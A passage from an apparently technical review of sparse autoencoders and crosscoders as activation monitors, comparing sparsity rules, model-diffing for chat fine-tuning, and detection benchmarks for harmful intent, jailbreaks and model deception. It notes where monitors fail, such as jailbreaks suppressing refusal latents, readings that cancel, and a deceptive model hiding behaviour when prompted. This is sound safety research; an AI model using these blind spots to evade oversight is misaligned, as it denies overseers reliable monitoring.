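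Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the conflict over AbsTopK. They trained every design with Gao and colleagues' recipe, including the auxiliary loss for dead latents, on 512 million tokens from Pythia. Zhu and colleagues used about 123 million tokens and larger values of k, and they list no remedy for dead latents in their training settings. Without one, dead latents might harm TopK more than AbsTopK, whose latents can fire with either sign. Nobody has tested this by running both recipes on the same model.

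Dead latents can't be the whole explanation, though. In the Sign-Aware study, AbsTopK had no dead latents on Pythia-1B's MLP output, yet its R² was 0.666, lower than the 0.711 of a Gated dictionary whose latents were mostly dead. The two designs also had different encoders.

Allowing negative readings can't make the best possible reconstruction worse, because the dictionary could still use only positive ones. A worse result must therefore come from the encoder or from training. Interference may be the cause, since it can produce a large negative score that displaces a real positive signal under AbsTopK. The lower error of the iSAE-ME fits this explanation, because its encoder can correct for interference. However, Nelson and colleagues did not give TopK the same encoder, so the improvement may be unrelated to negative readings.

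AbsTopK did much better than TopK on the synthetic data, with an error of 0.318 against 0.447 in the simpler version. Concept strengths in that data were negative as often as positive, so TopK could not represent it well with the same number of latents. TopK did better on real activations, which suggests that the strengths of real concepts are less evenly split between positive and negative.

These differences in reconstruction hardly affected concept detection. On Pythia-160M, sparse probing accuracy was 0.909 for TopK and 0.906 for AbsTopK. Zhu and colleagues found AbsTopK ahead on spurious correlation removal at all eight layers they tested, while Nelson and colleagues found TopK ahead. The test sets latents to zero, which Nelson and colleagues think may favour TopK, and Chanin had already found the test unreliable on synthetic data.

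### Whether two non-negative latents are enough

Two non-negative latents with exactly opposite directions can provide the same information for monitoring as one signed latent, and each gets its own description and alarm level. If both latents exist and work, the operator gains little from combining them into one signed latent.

The dictionary may lack one latent of an opposite pair, which would leave a blind spot. The synthetic test shows that this can happen when the dictionary is too small, and infrequent latents rarely have opposite partners, which is consistent with it. But many rare concepts, perhaps including "mentions a chemical weapon", have no meaningful opposite, so a missing partner isn't evidence of a blind spot.

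Even a complete pair may not have a fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues examined a pair in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered the model with each latent and had a language model judge which of the two the output resembled. The judge could not tell in 4% of cases when its examples came from the same text, but in 71% when they came from other texts. An alarm with one fixed label would fail on such a pair, and would also fail if a signed latent replaced the pair.

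Since most signed latents in the audit had unrelated sides, an operator should treat each side as a separate detector, with its own description, labelled test and alarm level. Suppose the positive side fires on 20 messages about weapons and the negative side on 200 cooking recipes. An alarm that ignores the sign would have a precision of 9% for weapons, while one that uses only the positive side would raise no false alarms. The monitor should also record the highest and lowest readings in a message separately, because averaging them would cancel out a reading of +3 on one token and −3 on another.

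The Sign-Aware study tested a two-sided alarm on synthetic sensor data, with separate thresholds for unusually high and low scores. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught more than 99% of deviations of either sign. But the directions of these deviations came from another signed dictionary trained on the same data. For deviations in random directions, the alarm caught only 1% to 2%, about what the false-alarm rate alone would produce.

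Separate thresholds for positive and negative readings can't recover concepts that cancel within a single reading. Suppose two unrelated concepts have directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of −0.5, and one signed latent covers both. With the best direction for that latent, it reads about 0.87 when only the first concept is present and −0.87 when only the second is. If both appear on the same token at equal strength, the reading is zero and crosses neither threshold. Two non-negative latents that point along the concepts' own directions would each read 0.5 on that token, so thresholds below 0.5 would catch both.

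## Two sparsity rules compared on a base model and its chat version

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can add behaviour that a safety team wants to monitor, such as refusing requests or deceiving users. To find the concepts it adds, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a single dictionary on both versions of a model. With an L1 penalty, 3,176 latents appeared to be new in the chat model, but a test showed that most of them were not. With BatchTopK, only 134 appeared to be new, and nearly all of these passed the same test.

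### One dictionary for two models

This kind of dictionary is a crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It takes the activations of both models on the same token, computes one set of readings, and reconstructs each model's activation with that model's own decoder directions:

z = rule(W_base x_base + W_chat x_chat + c)

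x̂_base = D_base z + b_base

x̂_chat = D_chat z + b_chat

Each latent therefore has one reading and two decoder directions. Unlike in most SAEs, the lengths of these directions are free to vary. If the base direction has length zero, the latent contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction, which suggests that fine-tuning created the concept. Minder and colleagues compare the two lengths, ℓ_base and ℓ_chat, with the score

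Δ = ½(1 + (ℓ_chat − ℓ_base) / max(ℓ_chat, ℓ_base))

A Δ of 0.5 means the base and chat directions are equally long, and a Δ of 1 means the base direction has zero length. A latent counts as chat-only if its Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

The L1 version adds a penalty to the squared errors of the two reconstructions:

λ Σ zᵢ(ℓ_base,i + ℓ_chat,i)

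Lindsey and colleagues considered replacing the sum of the two lengths with the length of both directions joined into one vector, √(ℓ_base² + ℓ_chat²), and suggested this for work where finding model-specific latents doesn't matter. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the sum, unlike the joint length, encourages latents to belong to one model. The L1 penalty therefore helps create the division into shared and model-specific latents that researchers then use as evidence.

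### How the L1 penalty makes old concepts look new

The first fault is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Let m be the latent's contribution to the base reconstruction, which is its reading multiplied by ℓ_base. The base model's part of the loss is

(0.3 − m)² + λm

The minimum is at m = 0.3 − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the latent's contribution shrinks from 1 to 0.6 in the chat model and from 0.3 to zero in the base model. Δ is then 1 and the latent looks new, although the concept is still in the base model's activations and is now part of the reconstruction error.

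This is the same arithmetic as ordinary shrinkage, but here it deletes one model's direction. BatchTopK does not penalize length, so the contributions could stay at 1 and 0.3, giving Δ = 0.85, which is below the cut-off for chat-only latents.

The second fault, latent decoupling, occurs when the base model's reconstruction does include the concept, but through other latents. Suppose a concept has the same direction and a strength of 1 in both models. It is present in both on 60 tokens, only in the chat model on 30, and only in the base model on 10. A crosscoder can represent it accurately with three latents, or with one latent for each model:

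| Latents used | Tokens on which they fire | L1 penalty | Total firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 60, 30 and 10 | 160λ | 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 90 and 70 | 160λ | 160 |

Each time the shared latent fires, it adds 2λ to the L1 penalty, because both of its directions have length 1. The total penalty is therefore the same for both solutions. The second solution uses one fewer latent, which helps when the dictionary has too few. But its "chat-only" latent fires on 90 tokens, and the base model also represents the concept on 60 of them.

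BatchTopK limits the number of firings, so the first solution leaves 60 more for other latents. This reasoning should also apply to TopK and JumpReLU, which limit or penalise the number of active latents too, but Minder and colleagues compared only L1 and BatchTopK.

### Latent Scaling

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It measures how much of a chat-only latent's contribution is present in each model, using the latent's chat direction d for both. For a set of target vectors yᵢ, one per token, it finds the factor β that minimises

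Σ ‖βzᵢd − yᵢ‖²

This is a least-squares problem with one unknown, and its solution is

β = Σ zᵢ(yᵢ·d) / (‖d‖² Σ zᵢ²)

If the latent is either on or off, β is proportional to the concept's strength in the target times the fraction of the latent's firings on which the target contains the concept. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat is near 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and near 1 for one that both models represent equally.

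They compute this ratio twice, with different targets. The error ratio, which detects complete shrinkage, uses what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. In the first example, this remainder contains the concept at a strength of 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.3. The reconstruction ratio, which detects decoupling, uses each model's reconstruction. In the second example, the base reconstruction contains the concept on 60 of the chat-only latent's 90 firings and the chat reconstruction contains it on all 90, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.67.

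Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both examples fail this test. The reconstruction limit is looser because other latents with overlapping directions raise that ratio even when a concept is new. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses similar scaling factors to study the side effects of fine-tuning, but treats them as a continuous scale instead of sorting latents into groups.

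### The counts for Gemma 2 2B

The main experiment compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at layer 13 of 26. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents, an L0 of about 100, and the same training mixture of web text and chats.

| Latents | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared (Δ from 0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only (Δ up to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only (Δ of 0.9 or more) | 3,176 | 134 |
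| Chat-only, but with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Both ratios below 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| Both ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| Both ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

Two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents fail the lenient limit of 0.6. Any latent that meets the stricter definition of chat-specific must also have both ratios below 0.6, so at most 982 of the 3,176 can meet it. A team that reviewed the whole list by hand would spend most of its time on concepts the base model already had.

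The L1 crosscoder also had fewer latents specific to the chat model at each of these limits. For BatchTopK, the last three rows include many latents with Δ below 0.9, so the cut-off is too strict for that crosscoder. An auditor who looked only at its 134 chat-only latents would miss hundreds of others that Latent Scaling identifies as mostly specific to the chat model.

Minder and colleagues also found direct signs of decoupling. In the L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so some may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept. The pairs can account for only a small part of the 2,132 failures. In most cases of decoupling, the base model's version of the concept is probably spread over several latents.

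Besides the sparsity rule, the two crosscoders differed in the starting length of their decoder directions (0.05 for L1 and 1.0 for BatchTopK), and only BatchTopK's loss included an auxiliary term for dead latents. There was also only one crosscoder per rule, so the experiment can't show how much the counts vary between random starts.

### Whether the latents affect the chat model's behaviour

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting the model's output. To measure the effect of selected latents, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added those latents' chat contributions, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Across 512 chats, they measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

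Using all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens, with almost no difference between the two crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured about as much of the overall change in behaviour as the BatchTopK one.

The two crosscoders differed in how easily an auditor could find the latents responsible. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens and the bottom half only 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When they ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top-ranked half almost matched BatchTopK on the early tokens. Someone who already has an L1 crosscoder can therefore recover much of the lost information without retraining it.

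Both crosscoders also left out a lot, including some of what fine-tuning changed. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activation that they failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part they did reconstruct.

### Latents for refusal, false information and personal questions

Several of BatchTopK's chat-only latents concern refusal, each with a different trigger. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, with a reading of 75.8 on "How to build a bomb?" and zero on a hostile remark about French people. Another fires on stereotypes, with a reading of zero on the bomb question and 47.9 on the remark. (The example prompts and steering results show that this second latent responds to stereotypes, although a summary table in the paper labels it as the one for harmful instructions.) A third fires on sensitive content generally, including both prompts, and a fourth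 fires after the model has refused.

Steering gave similar results. When Minder and colleagues added the harmful-instructions latent to the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the model first declined and cited safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, it first objected to harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then discussed cheese-making.

Two latents fire when a user states something false. They would help check whether a model corrects its users, but they don't detect the model's own falsehoods. Another latent responds to personal questions, especially those about the model. Its reading was 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?". Its reconstruction ratio was 0.43, close to the limit of 0.5, so it is a weaker example of a new concept than the refusal latents, whose ratios were 0.25 or lower.

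These examples don't show how well the latents would work as alarms, because a few prompts written to test a description can't give a latent's precision or recall. The paper doesn't report either. Which tokens a monitor reads also matters. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. For the latent that fires after a refusal, 97% of firings are on these markers, so a monitor that skipped formatting tokens would miss nearly all of that latent's firings.

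The L1 crosscoder had some comparable latents, but they ranked low by Δ. Its latent for requests beyond the model's knowledge ranked 2,598th of 3,176, and its latent for questions about the model's identity ranked 2,686th. BatchTopK's latents for similar concepts ranked 3rd and 47th of 134. The paper describes five L1 latents in detail. None of them is for false information or a specific kind of refusal, but the other 73,723 may still include latents for these concepts.

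One of those five fires on ethically complex questions and has a reconstruction ratio of 0.59, so it fails the test for being chat-specific. It could still be good for monitoring, because Latent Scaling measures whether a concept is new to the chat model, while monitoring only requires the concept to be readable.

### Other models and narrower changes

The causal test and the named latents come from one model pair and one layer, but Minder and colleagues repeated the counts on four more pairs. This table shows how many latents appeared to be new in the fine-tuned model, and the share of them with a ratio above 0.6:

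| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparently new | L1: share failing | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: share failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | none to test |

L1 produced many false discoveries on every pair, so the Gemma result probably wasn't due to one unlucky run. The last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK, which made no false discoveries there because no latent reached the cut-off. A result with no latents is of little use to someone who needs to know what the fine-tuning changed.

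BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues explain that a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it takes priority over a latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in only one model. They tried selecting the top latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that passed the test.

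Later experiments in which the true differences were known confirm that BatchTopK misses differences between models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) made artificial activations for two models from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. BatchTopK crosscoders learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving some latents for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially in small dictionaries, but usually also increased the number of latents wrongly labelled as exclusive.

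Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tested crosscoders on ten language models fine-tuned to have a specific quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. A crosscoder succeeded if one of the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model could be linked to the quirk through steering and the texts that activated it most strongly. A BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 200 succeeded on four or five of the ten models (the paper gives both figures), and one with k = 400 succeeded on four. Doubling k therefore didn't help, probably because latents shared with the base model took up the extra places too.

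Their own design keeps BatchTopK but reserves most of the dictionary for differences between the models, and adds a loss term for reconstructing those differences. It succeeded on all ten. When they applied it to two identical copies of a model, no latent appeared specific to either copy, so the added term did not create false differences in that test.

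## Detection tests on labelled harmful and deceptive text

Minder and colleagues supported their interpretation of the refusal latents with well-chosen prompts but did not measure precision or recall. Measuring these requires a large set of labelled messages and a baseline, usually a linear probe on the same activations. Most published tests use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful message a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

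### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

In a 2025 update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could detect prompts in which a user wants something harmful. They used the JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a prompt harmful even if a jailbreak, which is text written to get around a model's safety training, had made the model comply.

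The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and put some harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, using jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training data.

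A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. A classifier that used about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on new prompts from the same sources, but its performance dropped on the unfamiliar set. Smith and colleagues had expected this classifier to generalise better than the probe, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

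They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. Such a probe computes a weighted sum of all the readings plus a constant, so it can draw on the whole dictionary at once. The table shows how far its score fell below that of a probe on the raw activations:

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
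| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the readings together contained almost all the information the probe needed, so the single latent failed mainly because the dictionary had split the concept among many latents. On unfamiliar prompts, some of the useful information was probably in the reconstruction error.

A 0.048 drop in AUROC can greatly reduce the number of harmful prompts a detector catches. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 catches 98% of harmful prompts, while one with an AUROC of 0.951 catches about half.

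### Competing explanations

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the latents did worse. Even in a perfect dictionary, a few latents might not be able to express harmful intent, because it may depend on too many concepts or too much on the labellers' values. The dictionary might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It might also have latents for accidental features of the training prompts, which a classifier could use just as easily as the latents for harm. The researchers suspect a mixture of these causes.

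They acknowledge that the linear probe's success counts against the idea that harmful intent is too vague. One direction separated the two classes almost perfectly, even on prompts from new sources. But that direction could be a mixture of many concepts that the model represents separately. If so, a dictionary that gave each concept its own latent would be working as intended.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and that this was not really a test of SAEs. In his view, even a dictionary that perfectly decomposed the activations might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by removing latents that seem irrelevant to harm.

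One of the researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the dictionary failed to find the right concepts. People care about detecting harmful intent, so a method that fails at it loses some of its practical justification, whatever the reason.

Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that correlates strongly with the benchmark's definition of harm without matching it. A latent for that concept would predict the benchmark's labels less accurately than a probe, but might better predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. This is a good argument for using latents to understand a model, but a weaker one for using them in monitoring, where the operator decides what counts as harmful.

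The SAEs did help clean the data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because Alpaca contained questions while the harmful examples were all instructions. Smith and colleagues removed this difference before the final tests. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, so the comparison somewhat understates the SAEs' contribution.

### A broader test on 113 datasets

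Because a single task might happen to suit probes, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether an athlete plays basketball or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They ran their main experiments with JumpReLU dictionaries from Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones with TopK dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B.

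The researchers tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had other methods. For each task, they chose the classifier with the best validation score from a set of five standard methods, then chose again with SAE classifiers added to the set. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAEs slightly lowered the average test score.

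Labels for safety concepts are often scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs under these conditions by reducing the training data to as few as two examples and by randomly flipping up to half of the labels. They also varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these tests.

In the fourth condition, the test data differed from the training data, and SAE classifiers often generalised worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. It never fired on the French phrase. Someone who tested this latent only in English would have thought it nearly perfect, so a safety team should test its latents in every language its users write in.

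Less sparse dictionaries, those with a higher L0, also gave better classifiers, while the number of latents made little difference. This fits the synthetic experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where setting L0 too low damaged every latent.

One result favoured latents. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, about 25% of the labels checked differed from the combined vote of three language models. On the sentences that appeared to be mislabelled, a single latent for ungrammatical text was more accurate than logistic regression. But the regression classifier had also helped the researchers find wrong labels, so they did not need an SAE to discover them.

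### Reading whole messages

Most of these tests use only the last token of each text, while an alarm usually uses a latent's highest activation over a whole message. A 2024 Anthropic study found that classifiers using the highest activations of ReLU latents slightly beat probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain this. In their tests, SAE classifiers that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers could use every token and the baselines still used only the last one. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

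Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, got better results for SAEs on a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained a TopK dictionary with about 512,000 latents and k = 64 on ordinary text, then fine-tuned it on chats. When reading the latents, they replaced TopK with a single threshold that kept an average of 64 active per token, so each latent's reading no longer depended on the others.

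The researchers' tests included detecting harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts, and detecting wrong answers in GPT-4o's replies to difficult factual questions. For each task, they took every latent's largest pre-activation or reading across the passage and trained a classifier on about 1,000 selected latents. These classifiers beat linear probes on the last token's raw activation. For harassment, ten latents were nearly enough when training data was plentiful.

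Another method performed equally well. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activation that followed. This needed fewer labelled examples and generally worked better on unfamiliar data, but it requires extra computation for every passage. A probe or SAE that reads the activations from the model's normal run avoids both this extra computation and the risk that the added question prompts a deceptive model to hide its behaviour from the monitor.

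SAE classifiers trained on English passages generalised poorly to other languages, much like the "living room" latent. The favourable comparison also omits two strong alternatives. Tillman and Mossing did not test probes that learn which tokens to attend to, and they mention that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods for harassment and violence.

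The study's most informative result for choosing an activation rule is that performance barely changed when Tillman and Mossing trained the classifiers on each latent's largest pre-activation instead of its largest activation. Setting small scores to zero therefore made little difference when the classifier could combine 1,000 latents and each latent could fire anywhere in a passage.

The rule could still worsen detection when an alarm depends on one latent and one token. On a sentiment task where most of the information was in the last token, classifiers that used that token's pre-activations were competitive with a raw probe. This is expected because pre-activations are a linear function of the activation, so a linear classifier on enough of them amounts to an ordinary linear probe.

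### Jailbreaks

The largest reported gaps come from jailbreak detection. Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (2026), compared eight detection methods on six datasets and four models:

| Model | Probe on raw activations, AUROC | Probe on SAE latents, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

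Rahman does not name the dictionaries' activation rules in the published benchmark summary. The gap remained with wider dictionaries, nonlinear classifiers and other layers.

The SAE classifier scored 0.477 on Llama-3.1-8B, slightly below 0.5, which means it had learned nothing that carried over to the test data. A good AUROC is clearly possible on that model, and a dictionary that only lost information would push a detector's score towards 0.5. The result could reflect a poorly matched dictionary as much as a general weakness of SAEs.

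Rahman attributes the gap to the reconstruction loss, which trains a dictionary to reproduce directions along which activations vary a lot. Safe and unsafe prompts may instead differ along directions with little variance. In an analysis of safety-related directions, one component accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstructions but 58% of the variance in the reconstruction errors. If this explanation is right, changing the activation rule would help only to the extent that the autoencoder reconstructed the directions separating safe from unsafe prompts better, because autoencoders with any of the common rules are trained on squared error.

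The practical proposal is to use a linear probe to raise alerts and SAE latents to explain them. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets held out from training. Of the harmful prompts, 98% had a safety-related latent among their ten strongest. Without the same figure for harmless prompts, this doesn't show that the latents distinguish the two, but they only have to help a reviewer understand an alert the probe has already raised.

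Relying on a refusal latent to detect jailbreaks is especially risky. According to work reviewed in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025), a successful jailbreak can suppress the model's refusal mechanism. A latent that tracks this mechanism would then stay inactive during successful attacks, although it might detect attacks the model already resists.

Other studies are more favourable to SAEs. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), report macro F1 scores (F1 averaged over classes) above 0.8 on safety-related classification, better than classifiers using the model's raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that those baselines read only one token, while the SAE classifiers used several. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* tests steering rather than detection. Its defence,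 which changes latents while the model runs, clearly outperformed a similar method applied to raw activations across four models and thirteen attacks.

### Deception

Deception is harder to detect than harmful intent because a lie can look like an honest answer. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared raw activations with SAE latents from Gemma-2-27B, using a JumpReLU dictionary with 131,072 latents at layer 31 of 46. They trained on 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested on four kinds of lie from a separate benchmark.

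For each test, the table gives two AUROCs, one for logistic regression trained on the separate examples and one for a probe trained on half of the test set. The second probe uses the activation after a follow-up question about whether the model's last answer was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | Separate data: raw | Separate data: SAE | Half of test set: raw | Half of test set: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
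| About itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

SAE latents roughly matched raw activations, but in the first comparison both were near or below chance on three of the four tests, so the dictionary had little performance to lose. The probes trained on the test data are more informative because they show that the activations contained usable information about most of these lies, and that a classifier with access to every latent could recover nearly all of it. No test used a single latent, so the results don't show whether the dictionary has a readable "deception" latent.

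Moustafa and colleagues identify the two hazardous settings as the main exception, where SAE latents improved some scores. But across seven kinds of probe, the largest AUROC gain on wrong answers to hazardous questions was 0.01, and all seven had lower AUROC with SAE latents when the model denied hazardous knowledge. In the denial setting, one classifier's recall at the default threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.36 while its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it flagged more answers without separating lies from honest answers any better.

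An AUROC of 0.35 means that the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. The researchers suggest that the model represents a plain fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways, though they acknowledge that the mismatch between training and test data probably contributes. They found the same reversal on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, where the choice of layer also mattered far more than the choice between raw activations and latents did on Gemma. The AUROC for wrong answers to hazardous questions was 0.64 at one fifth of the model's depth and 0.31 at two thirds.

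*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* describes similarly uneven transfer for a related concept, whether the model recognises that a question has an answer. Probes on raw activations beat Gemma 2 autoencoder latents on data like the training data, and the latents transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

### How much the activation rule explains

None of these tests alone can show that the activation rule caused a gap between latents and probes. The harmful-intent and deception studies used only JumpReLU. A dictionary can also perform worse than a probe because of its directions, its training data or its L0, and linear probes outperform dictionaries even on synthetic data where every concept is a single direction. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs had no consistent advantage with either JumpReLU or TopK, which makes it less likely that the problem is specific to one of these rules,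 though they tested the two rules on different language models.

They also compared eight SAE designs, the seven in *SAEBench* plus a second version of ReLU, using the *SAEBench* dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents. Newer designs scored slightly higher on average across the 113 tasks when classifiers used 16 latents, but the trend was not statistically significant.

This is the broadest comparison of rules on labelled detection tasks, but the designs could still differ in how often they provide a single latent that works as an alarm. Chanin found on synthetic data that classifiers with 16 latents could not distinguish good dictionaries from one another, because several mediocre latents can together make up for the lack of a good one. Most of the 113 tasks also concern ordinary topics, which are probably more common in training text than harmful requests.

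Few tests vary the activation or sparsity rule and measure the effect on text labelled for harm, deception or refusal. In the closest detection test, Tillman and Mossing checked pre-activations by removing the rule's output from a harassment and violence monitor, and found little change. But they kept the same trained dictionary, so the test could not show how the rule had affected the dictionary's directions during training.

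The closest steering test is the HarmBench comparison by Zhu and colleagues, in which AbsTopK beat TopK and JumpReLU by a few points at most. They controlled JumpReLU's sparsity by adjusting its threshold by hand, so their results may not apply to JumpReLU dictionaries that learn a separate threshold for each latent.

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe-SAIL* that the conditions under which SAEs produce the most detailed safety latents are unexplored. A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because Smith and colleagues had already trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated dictionaries on chat data for the model and layer used in their harmful-intent study. Running the harmful-intent test on several dictionaries of each kind would show whether any rule produces a good single latent more often than the others.

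### Training data and refusal latents

There is clearer evidence that training data affects which safety concepts a dictionary learns. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two ReLU dictionaries on the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one with web text and the other with chats. Both had 32,768 latents and used the same settings and 400 million training tokens.

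The researchers then measured how well each dictionary represented the refusal direction, the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions. A single latent from the chat dictionary approximated this direction about as well as 32 latents from the web-text dictionary. The chat dictionary's most important latent fired at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction was less specific and often fired on words such as "bomb".

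A monitor that flags text when that second latent activates would also flag harmless discussions of terrorism. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text contains many references to harm but few harmful instructions, so a latent for the instructions would do little to lower the training loss. The same pressure against rare concepts applies under every rule.

The training data mattered more than the model version. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. These results come from one small model, one activation rule and one dictionary per condition. The tests measured reconstruction and steering, so they don't give the refusal latent's precision or recall.

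The harmful-intent study extends the result to JumpReLU and to detection. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat model were trained without any replies written by that model. Fine-tuning dictionaries on chats closed about half of the gap between latents and linear probes, and training new dictionaries entirely on chats worked about equally well. Adding examples of the target concept (the refusal prompts used to train the probes) made no significant difference, so the rest of the gap remained.

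A dictionary may not always need chat data to learn a refusal latent. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a dictionary trained on a base model and general text, which represented each activation with 50 of its 32,768 latents. One latent in the dictionary promotes the opening words of a refusal in the corresponding chat model. The search that found it compared 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers, but found no latent that marked the wrong answers as a group. The strongest candidates responded to topic, phrasing or format instead.

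That latent may be missing because the sparse autoencoder failed to capture the model's representation of invented answers, or because the model has no common representation of them. The results from GPT-4o show that a model can contain such information, because Tillman and Mossing's probes detected wrong answers much better than GPT-4o did when asked directly.

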